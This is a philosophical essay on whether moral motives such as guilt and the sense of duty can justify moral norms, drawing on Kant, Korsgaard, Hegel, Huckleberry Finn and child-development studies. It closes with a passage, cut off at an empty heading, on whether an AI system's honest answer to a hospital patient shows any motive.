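A tired nurse may feel nothing for a crying baby, and a baby makes no decisions that she could respect. She may still get up and feed him because she judges that it would be wrong not to. Kant thought that only a motive like hers gives an act moral worth. Lumer thinks that such motives can't justify any moral norm.

### How a judgement moves someone

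Suppose Tom judges that it would be wrong to break his promise to Ruth, and gives up a match on Tuesday to keep it. One explanation is that he has a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He needs his judgement as well as this desire, because the desire doesn't specify which act is right.

Guilt is another possible motive. Lumer distinguishes two emotions that people call guilt or a bad conscience. One is a fear of punishment or of losing someone's affection, which has become so general that the person no longer has a particular punishment in mind. The other, which he considers more mature, is a drop in self-esteem after a person judges himself morally.

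If Tom already feels uneasy on Monday when he thinks of ringing Ruth with an excuse, his unease can affect him in two ways. It can give him a new desire to be a good person for its own sake. It can also remind him that he would feel even worse on Tuesday evening, which he wants to avoid much as he would a hangover. If he breaks the promise anyway, he may want to make amends or punish himself. Or he may only want to feel better, and he might manage that by being especially generous to someone else, which wouldn't help Ruth.

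Some philosophers think the judgement can move Tom without a separate desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. In one, the belief that he ought to keep his promise moves him directly. In another, the belief produces a desire, and the two move him together. Some virtue theorists hold that a moral belief reliably motivates someone only if it is part of a full understanding of the situation and of how to live.

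Russ Shafer-Landau, who defends such a view, notes that people who resist a temptation usually say they did so because it was right, and don't mention a desire. He also describes a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds she has no motivation to study, and drops out after she discovers in a summer job that she loves carpentry. He thinks her belief explains why she enrolled, since she never had the desire. A Humean can reply that she wanted to please her parents, or that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like.

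Humeans also argue that beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways. If the facts don't match a belief, that counts against the belief, whereas a desire disposes us to change the facts. So it seems that no single state could be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little answers that one state could be both if it concerned two different propositions. Tom might believe that Ruth ought to get to hospital and, in the same state of mind, desire that she gets there.

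Lumer reports that psychologists have found no evidence of the separate way of deciding, by laws of reason, that Kant supposed. People weigh the advantages and disadvantages of their options, and moral considerations are only some of these. He also cites evidence that people's moral judgements and actions are quite independent of each other.

The dispute makes little difference to whether these motives can ground norms, because on every account Tom has to make the judgement before it can motivate him. It also does not matter here that many philosophers now think the simplest form of judgement internalism is too strong, as Eggers reports.

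### The case against these motives

Lumer states some of the premises needed for his conclusion. Others have to be reconstructed.

1. A moral judgement causes every motive of this kind. This is Lumer's own definition of moral motives in the narrow sense.
2. Moral feelings such as guilt and indignation therefore can't explain the judgements that cause them. Lumer makes this point himself, in reply to psychologists who trace moral judgements to emotions.
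3. Someone who judges an act wrong already accepts a norm against it. This premise is reconstructed.
4. A reason that assumes a norm is right can't ground that norm. Lumer says the same about moral intuitions, but applying it to motives is reconstruction.
5. If people accepted a different norm, the same motives would support that one. This premise is also reconstructed.
6. A motive that would support whichever norm people accepted can't show them which norm to accept. This too is reconstructed.

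It follows that motives from moral judgement can't ground norms.

Suppose that doctors in Norton must tell dying patients the truth when they ask, while doctors in Sutton must hide it. People in the two towns are equally conscientious. A Norton doctor who tells a comforting lie can't sleep afterwards, and neither can a Sutton doctor who lets the truth slip out. People in both towns admire doctors who keep their town's norm when it is hard, and are indignant when a doctor breaks it.

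Weston has no norm on the matter yet, and sends a doctor called Nora to find out which one to adopt. The sleepless nights don't help her choose, because she would find as many in one town as in the other. She also can't choose the norm that would make Weston's doctors feel less guilty, since they won't feel guilty about either until they have accepted one. Sympathy and respect are more useful to her, because she can find out how the patients and their families fared, and whether the patients wanted to know. The answers may favour different norms, but she can use them before she has accepted either.

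Real towns may differ less than these two, if Breakey is right about shared duties. But wide agreement wouldn't help the sense of duty ground a norm. People everywhere may condemn theft because everyone needs some secure possessions. If so, this need gives them a reason to have the norm, not their guilt about stealing.

### Three difficulties for the argument

Nora badly wants to do the right thing, and she wanted this before she accepted either norm. So someone can have at least one moral motive before accepting the norm in question. But her desire only gives her a reason to look for the right norm. It would move her to tell the truth if she came to believe that Norton's norm was right, and to lie if she came to believe that Sutton's was. Her case therefore shows that the argument needs the claim that these motives would support any norm, as well as the claim that they come too late.

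People can also use one norm to support another. If Nora already accepts that nobody should deceive those who trust them, she can infer that Weston's doctors should be honest. Her sense of duty then gives her a reason to adopt a norm she was unsure about. Much everyday moral argument works this way, so moral motives can help people decide which norms to have. But this support depends on a norm she already accepts, and someone who doubts that norm too will need another kind of reason.

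A further difficulty is that guilt can outlast the judgement behind it. A Norton doctor might no longer believe in the norm but still feel dreadful if she lied. This gives her a reason to tell the truth that doesn't assume the norm is right. However, it is an equally good reason to get rid of the guilt, perhaps by practising in Sutton until she gets used to lying. The doctors in Sutton have the same kind of reason to keep their own norm. Guilt of this kind makes it unpleasant to change an established norm, but it can't show which norm Weston should establish.

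### Whether the feelings come first

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz reject Lumer's claim that moral judgements cause moral feelings. They hold that the feeling usually comes first and leads to the judgement. If they are right, indignation might exist before anyone accepts a moral norm, and could perhaps ground one.

Lumer discusses the best-known evidence for such a view, which comes from imagined cases about a runaway trolley. In one case, people can save five lives by switching the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. About 90 per cent say they would. In another, they can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and only 10 per cent say they would. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the difference to an evolved inhibition against seriously harming someone at close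 quarters.

Lumer objects that physical closeness can't be the whole explanation. If the stranger stands on a trapdoor that people can open by remote control, 37 per cent are willing to drop him, still far fewer than would switch the track. He adds that these studies don't identify the emotion. People might pity the stranger, shrink from doing something dreadful, fear a murder charge or have a bad conscience. The distinction matters because pity could help to ground a norm against pushing people off bridges, whereas a bad conscience probably means that people already accept one.

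Lumer argues against the general claim that feelings come first, on the grounds that moral feelings are too sophisticated, and vary too much between cultures, to be direct reactions to what people see or imagine. For example, people have to know a purity rule to be disgusted by a breach of it. This is plausible for most guilt and indignation, but it doesn't rule out that some reactions are more primitive.

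Even a primitive reaction wouldn't be enough to ground a moral norm. If some people feel disgust at a harmless way of eating before they have any norm about it, grounding the norm in their disgust wouldn't be circular, because the disgust doesn't assume that the norm is right. But it gives people who don't share it no reason to accept the norm, and two groups with different dislikes couldn't use it to settle a dispute. It would therefore lack the subject universality that a shared standard requires.

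### The Kantian reply

Kant would deny that the sense of duty supports just any norm people happen to accept. In the *Groundwork*, he argues that once we set aside everything a person wants and every result he hopes for, only the form of a law, its holding for everyone, can determine his will. A person who acts from duty must therefore act only on principles (Kant calls them maxims) that he could will as universal laws.

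Kant's example is a man in need who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow anything by making one. So he can't consistently will both his own false promise and a world in which everyone in need makes such promises.

The same test seems to help Nora. A Sutton doctor's maxim might be to comfort dying patients by telling them that their treatment is working whenever the truth would make them miserable. If all doctors did this, and everyone knew it, patients would have no reason to believe good news and the lie would comfort nobody. Norton's norm passes, because telling the truth still works when everyone does it. If the test is sound, the conscientious doctors in Sutton have misunderstood their duty, and the sense of duty, properly understood, doesn't support both norms equally.

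Kantians also have an answer to the charge of circularity. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Someone who asks this wants a reason, and to have a reason he must act on some principle he can endorse. So a person who asks why he should keep promises is already committed to acting on such a principle, though not to the norm he doubts. If moral norms follow from this commitment, Kantians can justify them to him without begging the question.

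Korsgaard then argues that people find reasons in the ways they think of themselves, for example as a doctor, a father or a citizen. They can give up many of these roles, but they need some such view of themselves to act at all, because they are human beings who reflect. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity. She also argues that he must value other people's humanity, because reasons are not private. If Ruth calls Tom's name in the street, he can't easily hear it as mere noise. When he stops, he treats her call as a reason to stop.

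### Hegel's charge of emptiness

In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1820), G. W. F. Hegel objects that a duty to act on universal laws has no content of its own. He argues that a world without property contains no contradiction, and neither does a world without people. Theft contradicts something only if we have already decided that there should be property. On this view, Kant's test can show that a doctor's lie conflicts with a practice of trusting doctors, but not that there should be such a practice.

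Korsgaard gives one of the best-known answers in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). She argues that the contradiction lies in what the person himself wills. The man who borrows money on a false promise wills to get it by using people's trust in promises, but he also wills a world in which this method no longer works. We don't have to assume that promising is a good practice, because he relies on it himself.

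This answers Hegel's objection as far as false promises are concerned, but the test gives doubtful results elsewhere:

- It forbids some innocent maxims. Someone may go to the bakery at seven because it is empty then. If everyone did the same, it would be full, and he wouldn't achieve his purpose.
- It is less effective against violence, which doesn't depend on other people's trust. Schopenhauer's Caius gave up his plan to kill his rival because his maxim could not have been a universal law. But killing rivals would still get rid of them if everyone did it. Korsgaard recognises that such cases are harder. A Kantian can say that Caius would also have to fear for his own life, but this seems a poor explanation of why he shouldn't kill.
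- The result depends on how people describe what they are doing. A Sutton doctor might lie only to patients who have less than a week to live and whose families have asked her to. So few patients would meet these conditions that the others could still trust good news. Kant can reject a maxim that someone invents to pass the test, but this may really be the principle she acts on.

Kantians can avoid some of these results by using another of Kant's formulas, which requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. This formula has enough content to count against particular acts. Caius would treat his rival as an obstacle, and Judith would be managing Walter without his knowledge if she lied to him. But a person who doubts moral norms may also doubt that he must treat everyone as an end.

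Korsgaard herself separates the claim that a free person must act on some law from the question of whom that law must cover. A selfish man could act on a law that covers only his own life and requires him to serve his long-term interests. She needs a further argument, that reasons are not private, to show that he must consider other people.

That further argument is the weakest part of the reply. Tom may stop when Ruth calls because people who call his name often have something useful to tell him. Even if he realises that she has a reason to want his attention, it doesn't follow that he shares that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Korsgaard's claim that people and other animals can tell us what to do and make us do it, and comments that most philosophers, including some sympathetic to Kant, find this idea elusive.

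So Kantians can plausibly say that anyone who acts for reasons must be committed to acting on principles, but the selfish man's principles fit this commitment as well as anyone's. A duty to value everyone's humanity would rule out most bad norms, but the selfish man can doubt that duty without obviously contradicting himself. To answer Hegel's charge, Kantians must show how the commitment leads to the duty. Many of them believe they can, but philosophers still disagree about this.

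If the argument about what rational people must will succeeds, it would justify the norm. Accepting the argument would produce the sense of duty that moves someone to follow the norm, much as Kant regards the feeling of respect as an effect of the law. Guilt, pride and indignation still could not ground moral norms, because people can feel them about norms that fail Kant's test.

### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

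The desire to do right may be unable to ground a norm, and Michael Smith also denies that it is the motive a good person should have. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues for a form of judgement internalism by asking what happens when people change their minds about a moral question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two women who disagree about abortion. Jones thinks it is wrong and protests outside a clinic. Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Smith thinks that Jones's motivation changes because of what it is to make a moral judgement. Externalists instead think that moral judgements move people only when combined with a separate desire. Smith argues that externalists can explain the change only by a desire to do the right thing, whatever that happens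 to be.

He calls this "a fetish or moral vice". He says good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. If Tom wanted only to do what was right, and drove Ruth to hospital because this happened to be right, he would care about her only as a way of satisfying that desire, and she might well be disappointed to learn this.

David Copp and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that wanting to do right doesn't stop a person from caring directly about other people. Copp adds that externalists don't need this desire in their explanation, because a good person might be disposed to want whatever she judges right without first wanting to do right as such.

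Svavarsdóttir thinks something like the desire Smith rejects does play a part, namely a concern to be moral, which includes being honest, fair, kind and considerate. When someone comes to judge that she ought to help a stranger, this concern leads her to want to help. She need not think about rightness for this to happen, and the new desire may later become independent of the concern that produced it. For example, someone who begins visiting an old neighbour because she thinks she should may go on visiting because she likes him.

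Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997), gives cases in which it would be strange to demand a more direct concern than the desire to do what is right. In one, a father finds out that his son is a murderer and judges that he ought to go to the police, though he knows the state will execute the boy. He goes because he thinks it is right. We wouldn't think better of him if he also had a direct desire to hand over his son.

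Smith's objection is strongest against someone who wants to do right and cares about nothing else. Lillehammer's example of the father shows that the desire to do right can be admirable when a person's affections would lead him to do wrong. This desire is also useful when people discover that they have been wrong. A Sutton doctor who cares only about following Sutton's norm has no reason to listen to Nora's questions, but one who wants to do right has a reason to reconsider the norm.

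Moral motives don't escape the circularity argument, whichever side of this dispute is right. If Smith is right, Jones's new motives depend on her new judgement, so they can't give her a reason to make it. If Svavarsdóttir is right, the concern to be moral may exist before the judgement. But if that concern includes honesty and fairness, it already assumes some norms, and if it is only a desire to do whatever is right, Nora can't use it to choose a norm.

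### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up among people who regard helping a slave escape as theft, and he believes it too. As they approach the place where Jim expects to be free, Huck feels more and more guilty, because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm.

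Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two armed men looking for runaway slaves ask who is on the raft, Huck can't bring himself to tell them. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels bad, but he reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

Later he tries again and writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is. He immediately feels clean of sin. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him, decides "All right, then, I'll *go* to hell", and tears up the letter.

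Rozeboom thinks Huck deserves more credit than he would if he had helped Jim only to make Jim feel he owed him a favour. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck helps Jim because he sees that Jim is a person like himself, and that this is what makes the act right, although Huck doesn't recognise it as a moral reason.

The story also shows how moral motives can support a bad norm. Huck's guilt about helping Jim and his relief after writing the letter are just what a conscientious boy would feel if the norm were good, so he couldn't have learned from them that it was wrong. His feelings for Jim could have given him a reason to reject the norm, because they don't depend on accepting it.

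Huck doesn't use his sympathy this way. He never concludes that slavery is wrong, and thinks only that he is too wicked to do his duty. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), suggests that people in Huck's position should let their sympathies help them revise their principles. Bennett adds that sympathy can also mislead people, and that they then need principles to correct it. Huck, for example, feels sorry for Miss Watson too. To reject the norm on the basis of sympathy, he would have to consider everyone it affects and see how much more Jim stands to lose than she does.

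A Kantian can say that Huck's guilt isn't the true sense of duty, because slavery treats people merely as means. This is a good criticism of the norm behind his guilt, but Huck can't tell by introspection whether his sense of duty is the true one. He would have to examine the norm itself, using either Kant's test or his feelings for Jim.

### What these motives achieve

Motives from moral judgement matter most when other motives are too weak to make someone act morally. For Tom, the match was worth 10, his concern for Ruth 3 and avoiding the neighbours' disapproval 8. If Ruth believes his excuse, there will be no disapproval, and his concern alone won't keep him from going. But if he expects to feel guilty, and avoiding guilt is also worth 8 to him, he will still keep his promise. He would feel guilty even if nobody found him out, so guilt can stop him in the same cases where Hume's knave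 would cheat.

Indignation helps enforce moral norms by moving people to punish at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Lumer reports that people usually accept only offers close to an equal division and may reject an offer of 20 per cent, although a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero. He attributes these refusals to indignation and a desire for revenge. Most proposers avoid very low offers, either because they want to be fair or because they expect a refusal.

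Lumer relies on people's sense of their own moral worth to strengthen weak sympathy. This motive isn't perfectly reliable, since people sometimes ignore their own judgements, but it can work even when sympathy is absent. By the end of a long shift, the nurse may be too tired to feel anything for the baby. If she still thinks that neglecting him would be wrong, and couldn't respect herself if she did it, she will give him his milk.

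## Checking the result against how people learn morality

The tired nurse learned, probably as a child, to think that neglecting a baby is wrong, and psychologists have studied how children come to make such judgements. At the end of his 2002 paper, Lumer claims that the moral criteria people develop for themselves, instead of taking them over from others, come only from motives close to morality and the interest in cooperation, and not from pure reason. On this view, the motives that can justify norms are also the ones that lead people to form their own moral criteria.

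### What the claim would show

If Lumer is right, people have these motives before they accept moral norms, and the motives are strong enough to affect how they think. That would help to meet the motivation condition, but it would also be awkward for Kantians who think that only reason can give people a moral standard they haven't copied from someone else.

The way people learn morality wouldn't show that the resulting norms are justified. People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat a belief as true or false merely because of where it came from. If a girl believes a mushroom is poisonous because she dreamed it, the mushroom may still be poisonous. Even if a king introduced a norm against theft only to protect his treasure, his subjects may still have good reasons to keep the norm. A norm can also come from sympathy and be bad, such as a norm that hospitals treat the patient with the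 saddest story first.

Still, the origin of a belief can matter. If the girl's father called every mushroom poisonous, his warning would be no evidence that this one is. Similarly, a child's parents in Sutton might teach her that doctors should lie to the dying, but would have taught her the opposite if the family had lived in Norton. If she had instead formed her view by seeing how patients fared, different facts would have led her to a different view.

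Lumer's claim could also become true by definition. If we say that a child has developed a criterion for herself only when it comes from sympathy, respect or an interest in cooperation, no evidence could count against it. We need some other sign that the criterion is her own.

### Piaget's marbles and Kohlberg's stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget played marbles with boys and asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys treated the rules as sacred and thought they came from adults. Older boys thought the players could change them if everyone agreed. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget explained the difference by two kinds of respect. A small child's respect for her parents is one-sided, since they give orders and she obeys. Among playmates respect is mutual, because none of them can command the others, so they have to agree.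 Vaish and Tomasello write in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality* that Piaget thought children under 8 or 9 judge only from respect for authority.

Piaget's account of the older boys fits Lumer's view quite well. Players who need each other's consent have an interest in cooperation, and they respect one another, not a law. But the rules of marbles are conventions, and a boy who thinks the players can agree on a new way to shoot needn't think they can agree to make hitting all right.

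The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work. He told people stories, such as one about a man named Heinz who can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and asked whether Heinz should steal it. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in their answers, and he sorted the reasons into six stages. The table applies these stages to Tom's promise to drive Ruth to hospital.

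| Stage | What counts | A reason for Tom to keep his promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | He will get into trouble if he doesn't |
| 2 | Exchange | Ruth may do him a favour later |
| 3 | Good relations | A good neighbour wouldn't let her down |
| 4 | Social order | Society depends on people keeping their word |
| 5 | Agreement and rights | Everyone could agree to a rule that protects them all |
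| 6 | Universal principles | He could accept no other principle from everyone's point of view |

The reasons in stages 2 and 5 of Kohlberg's theory of moral development appeal to an interest in cooperation, while the reasoning in stage 6 resembles Kant's test. If people went through these stages in order and reached the last one by reasoning alone, Lumer's claim would be false. But Kohlberg found so few people who consistently reasoned at stage 6 that he eventually stopped scoring it.

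The order of the stages also depends partly on Kohlberg's own moral philosophy. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes how he restricted morality to conscious reasoning and ranked concern for justice above self-interest and social influence. Campbell and Christopher (1996) object that developmental theories in this Kantian tradition can't explain how people come to reason in other ways. If a theory makes Kantian reasoning the goal of development, its ranking of that reasoning above sympathy is not evidence that morality comes from reason.

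Piaget and Kohlberg both relied on what people could put into words. A three-year-old may feel sympathy for a crying playmate and give him her biscuit long before she can explain why.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because people get punished for it. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this and devised a test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A researcher tells a child about an act, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong in another school or if the head teacher allowed it, and asks the child why.

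By their fourth birthday, most children said that hitting and stealing would be wrong anywhere and whatever the teacher said, usually giving the harm as the reason. They thought chewing gum in class was wrong only if there was a rule against it. According to Smetana and colleagues (2012), children begin to make this distinction at three, though they make it more reliably by four.

MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* quotes a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy hit another child. She said there was a rule against hitting hard, but that hitting hard would be wrong even without the rule, because "he could get hurt and start to cry."

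To find out where children might learn this, Nucci and Turiel watched children aged three to five in Californian preschools. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (1976) reports their preliminary results, which cover 98 incidents at four schools. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis classed 48 as moral, because someone suffered an injury or loss, and 50 as conventional. The researchers also interviewed children who had seen 46 of the incidents, and in 43 cases the child's view matched the judge's.

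When a child hurt another or took his things, a child responded in 82.5 per cent of cases, nearly always the victim. About two thirds of these responses were emotional, and in a third of them the child hit back or did something similar. When a child broke a convention, only adults responded in all but four cases, usually with an order or a request. Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of incident, so the children probably did not learn the difference from how severely adults scolded them.

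Preschoolers also give their peers different explanations for the two kinds of rule. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments*, children who had to justify a punishment cited the rule when someone had put a toy in the wrong box, but when someone had stolen something, they mostly just said that he stole.

Turiel's test provides the sign that Lumer's claim needs. A child who still thinks hitting is wrong when her teacher permits it isn't just repeating what authority tells her. She objects because of what happens to the person who gets hit. She knows this from experience, so her objection doesn't come from pure reason in Kant's sense. But she does use reason when she concludes that hitting would also be wrong in other schools.

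It is less clear whether her criterion comes from sympathy, because the test measures her judgement and not the motive behind it. Turiel thinks that a child recognises that the act is wrong by seeing the harm. The girl who saw John hit someone may have felt sorry for the victim, but she may also have feared that John would hit her next, or have noticed, without feeling much herself, that people mind being hurt.

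Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters. If children somewhere think that eating a forbidden food would be wrong whatever anyone said, their norm passes Turiel's test, even though sympathy and cooperation may have done nothing to produce it. Lumer would then have to say that the children adopted the norm from others, and the test alone could no longer identify criteria that people develop for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that passing the test shows at most that a judgement is moral rather than conventional, not that it is correct, though writers in this field sometimes argue as if it showed both.

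### What children say moves them

Children can know why an act is wrong without being moved by that reason. In *Why be moral? Children's explicit motives for prosocial-moral action*, Sengsavang, Willemsen and Krettenauer (2015) therefore asked 195 Canadian children aged 4 to 12 why they themselves would want to behave well. The children watched videos of puppets who disagreed about things like being kind, then answered five questions about helpful acts and five about harmful ones.

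The most common reasons, 38 per cent of the total, concerned other people's needs and feelings. But the reasons varied with the kind of act, as shown by the average number of questions a child answered with each kind of reason.

| Reason | Helpful acts (out of 5) | Harmful acts (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's needs and feelings | 2.05 | 1.26 |
| Rules, or what one should do | 0.55 | 1.06 |
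| Consequences for oneself | 0.37 | 1.37 |

Concern for others, which is close to sympathy, mattered most when the children talked about helping. When they talked about not hitting or stealing, they were at least as likely to mention what might happen to themselves. Some of these answers expressed fear of getting hurt, but others, such as that an unkind child will have no friends, were closer to an interest in cooperation.

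That interest can make children unfair to outsiders. Killen (2018), in *The origins of morality*, agrees with Michael Tomasello that cooperation was central to early human social life, but points out that cooperation also helps groups pursue their own benefit at the expense of justice to others. So even if children's first criteria come from cooperation, those criteria might not protect a newcomer in the playground.

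### Pointing out the victim's distress

When a child hurts someone, a parent can try to make the child feel what the victim feels. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman called this induction. A mother might say, "He's crying because you knocked his tower over." Hoffman contrasted induction with power assertion, which includes force and threats, and with love withdrawal, as when a parent refuses to speak to the child. In studies from the 1960s onwards, he found that children whose mothers often used induction tended to show more guilt about harming others and more consideration for them. Children whose mothers often used power assertion tended to show less of both.

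Hoffman's explanation begins with the distress a child already feels when someone else cries. Her mother points out the crying and shows her that she caused it, which turns the distress into guilt. Some pressure may help, because otherwise the child might not stop to listen. But if her mother shouts at her, she will probably think about her own danger instead of the boy's tower.

These studies mostly compared families, so they can't show by themselves that induction made the children considerate. It is easier to reason with a child who is already considerate, and parents may resort to force with one who isn't. The preschool teachers whom Nucci and Turiel watched often used something like induction. In 54 per cent of their responses to moral incidents, they gave a reason about the victim's injury or loss, and in 39 per cent they tried to get the victim to tell the other child how being the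 victim felt. This shows that adults teach this way, but not how well it works.

If Hoffman is right, his findings fit Lumer's claim, since induction uses sympathy that the child has before she accepts the norm. But parents can also use induction to teach norms that sympathy wouldn't otherwise support. A father might tell his daughter that her grandmother will cry if she marries outside the faith. The grandmother really would be upset, but only because she accepts the norm herself. The daughter's sympathy gives her a reason not to upset her grandmother, and perhaps also a reason to wish that people didn't have this norm.

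### Willing and supervised compliance

A child may tidy up only because her mother is watching, or because she has accepted the task as her own. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, studied this difference in 108 Iowa children, observed at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In one task, the mother asked the child to put away many toys. In the other, she told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a shelf.

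Observers coded the child's behaviour in half-minute segments. They recorded committed compliance if she moved eagerly from one pile of toys to the next, or looked at the shelf, said "no touch" and turned away. They recorded situational compliance if she cooperated half-heartedly and needed her mother to keep her on task. The table gives the percentage of segments in each category. The remaining segments include various kinds of disobedience.

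| | 14 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying, committed | 14 | 29 |
| Tidying, situational | 14 | 32 |
| Forbidden toys, committed | 40 | 85 |
| Forbidden toys, situational | 9 | 4 |

The researchers also observed the children without their mothers. The older children had five minutes to finish tidying. At every age, the children spent eight minutes with the forbidden toys, and for one of those minutes a stranger came in and played with some of the toys. Children who had shown more committed compliance kept the rules better when they were alone. Situational compliance didn't predict better behaviour in either task, and with the forbidden toys it predicted worse behaviour. These results held when the researchers allowed for how forcefully each mother controlled her child.

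Children who readily left the forbidden toys alone were not especially likely to tidy up by themselves, so the study gives little support to the idea that a child acquires one general conscience. An earlier study, Kochanska and Aksan's *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, also found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted how well they kept rules at preschool age, but situational compliance did not.

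Both studies observed children without assigning them to different kinds of upbringing, so some of the link may come from temperament. More fearful children showed more committed compliance with the forbidden toys, though not with the tidying. A child who eagerly tells herself not to touch may therefore be anxious. Or she may love her mother, and Lumer puts love in a different group from sympathy and respect. He can reply that a child who adopts her mother's rule about toys hasn't developed a moral criterion for herself. That is a fair answer, but it means these studies support his claim less than they might seem to.

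Other studies suggest something similar. Feldman, in *Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers*, observed 90 toddlers and found more self-regulated compliance when adults combined control with warmth. *From compliance to self‐regulation* uses data on 1,364 children and describes a progression from situational compliance to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. If children usually develop this way, a parent who has to stand over a two-year-old needn't conclude that the lesson has failed.

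### Mild and severe threats

Experiments can separate the effect of a threat from the effect of a child's temperament. In 1963, experimenters told 22 preschool children not to play with an attractive toy and threatened each child either mildly or severely. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* reports that none of them played with it when left alone. Afterwards, the mildly threatened children liked the toy less than they had before, and less than the severely threatened children did.

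Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, tested whether such an effect would last. He told children not to play with a very desirable toy, under either a high or a low threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, those who had resisted got another chance to play with it, without any threat. The children who had heard the low threat were much less likely to play with the toy.

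Freedman explains this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their conduct doesn't fit what they think, and may change what they think to remove the conflict. A child who obeys a severe threat can explain his obedience by the threat. A child who obeys a mild one has less of an excuse for missing the fun, so he may decide that he doesn't want the toy much or that he isn't the sort of boy who plays with forbidden things. He can still believe this when the threat has gone.

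Recent evidence casts some doubt on the theory. Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a related experiment in which people argue for something they disagree with. The theory predicts that they will change their minds more if they feel they had a choice. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, describe the result as a failed replication and the project as the largest of its kind. This doesn't refute Freedman's result, because the children in his experiment were resisting a temptation, and he measured what they did weeks later. But it weakens the theory's explanation of his result, and one experiment from 1965 is weak evidence for advice to parents.

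Rewards may have a similar drawback. Sengsavang and colleagues cite experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which infants of 14 to 18 months helped adults without being asked or rewarded. Young children helped just as often when their parents were absent, but offering them rewards made them less motivated to help.

Laurin and Joussemet (2017) report that, in research on motivation, children are more likely to adopt rules as their own when adults support their autonomy than when adults use controlling methods. Together with the other studies, this suggests that parents who want a rule to last should use just enough pressure to get the child to follow it, give her a reason she can understand, and stay on good terms with her. The evidence that constant supervision and severe threats work badly is stronger than the evidence that any one alternative works well.

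People can keep following a rule that isn't worth following. Nobody would have suffered if the children in Freedman's experiment had played with the toy, and a mild threat could presumably have deterred them from sharing their sweets too.

### Whether an instilled motive is one's own

If a mother's words made her daughter care about other children's feelings, one might think the concern really belongs to the mother. The daughter may feel that it is her own, but feeling that a motive is one's own is not enough to make it so. Hoffman noticed that children often remember what a parent taught them but forget who said it, so the thought comes to feel like their own.

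But nobody chooses her first motives. A child who was sympathetic from birth didn't choose her sympathy either, and it would be odd to say that her concern belongs to her genes rather than to her. What matters is what people can later do with the motives they start with.

Maibom sees a conflict between being moved by empathy and being morally autonomous. For a Kantian, a person is autonomous only if she acts on a law she gives herself, and a feeling that comes over her isn't such a law. On this standard, sympathy would be no more her own if she had acquired it without her parents' help. On a less demanding standard, a motive is her own when she can examine it and would keep it if she knew where it came from.

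The woman whose parents made her hand in every coin she found can be compared with one whose parents asked her to imagine how the person who lost it would feel. Both women read about child-rearing and recognise what their parents did. The first may wish she could get rid of her guilt. The second can see that her parents trained her too, but she still minds that the person who lost the coin may be upset. Her motive survives the discovery, as the stability condition requires, and she can call it her own with as much right as anyone can claim their motives.

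A thorough upbringing can make someone approve of motives she would be better without. Huckleberry Finn thinks his guilt about helping Jim is right and his sympathy is wicked. If approving of a motive were enough to make it one's own, his guilt would be more his own than his sympathy. It also matters whether he could have discovered his mistake. His upbringing taught him what to feel about runaway slaves but not to ask what slavery did to them, and he learned something about that only because he shared a raft with Jim.

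Parents who point out how an action upsets someone else give a child a way to check what they teach her. If they tell her that borrowing a friend's pencil will upset him, and she finds that he doesn't mind, she can stop worrying about borrowing it. A child who knows only that she will be punished for borrowing can't check the rule by seeing whether her friend minds.

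## Judging whether a trained AI system's conduct has such grounds

Suppose Walter's hospital lets patients ask an AI system questions at night. Walter asks whether his treatment is working, and the system answers truthfully that it isn't. Judith would have told him the same out of respect. The system's answer is just as honest as hers, but it doesn't show that the system respects Walter or has any motive at all.

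### One answer, two questions

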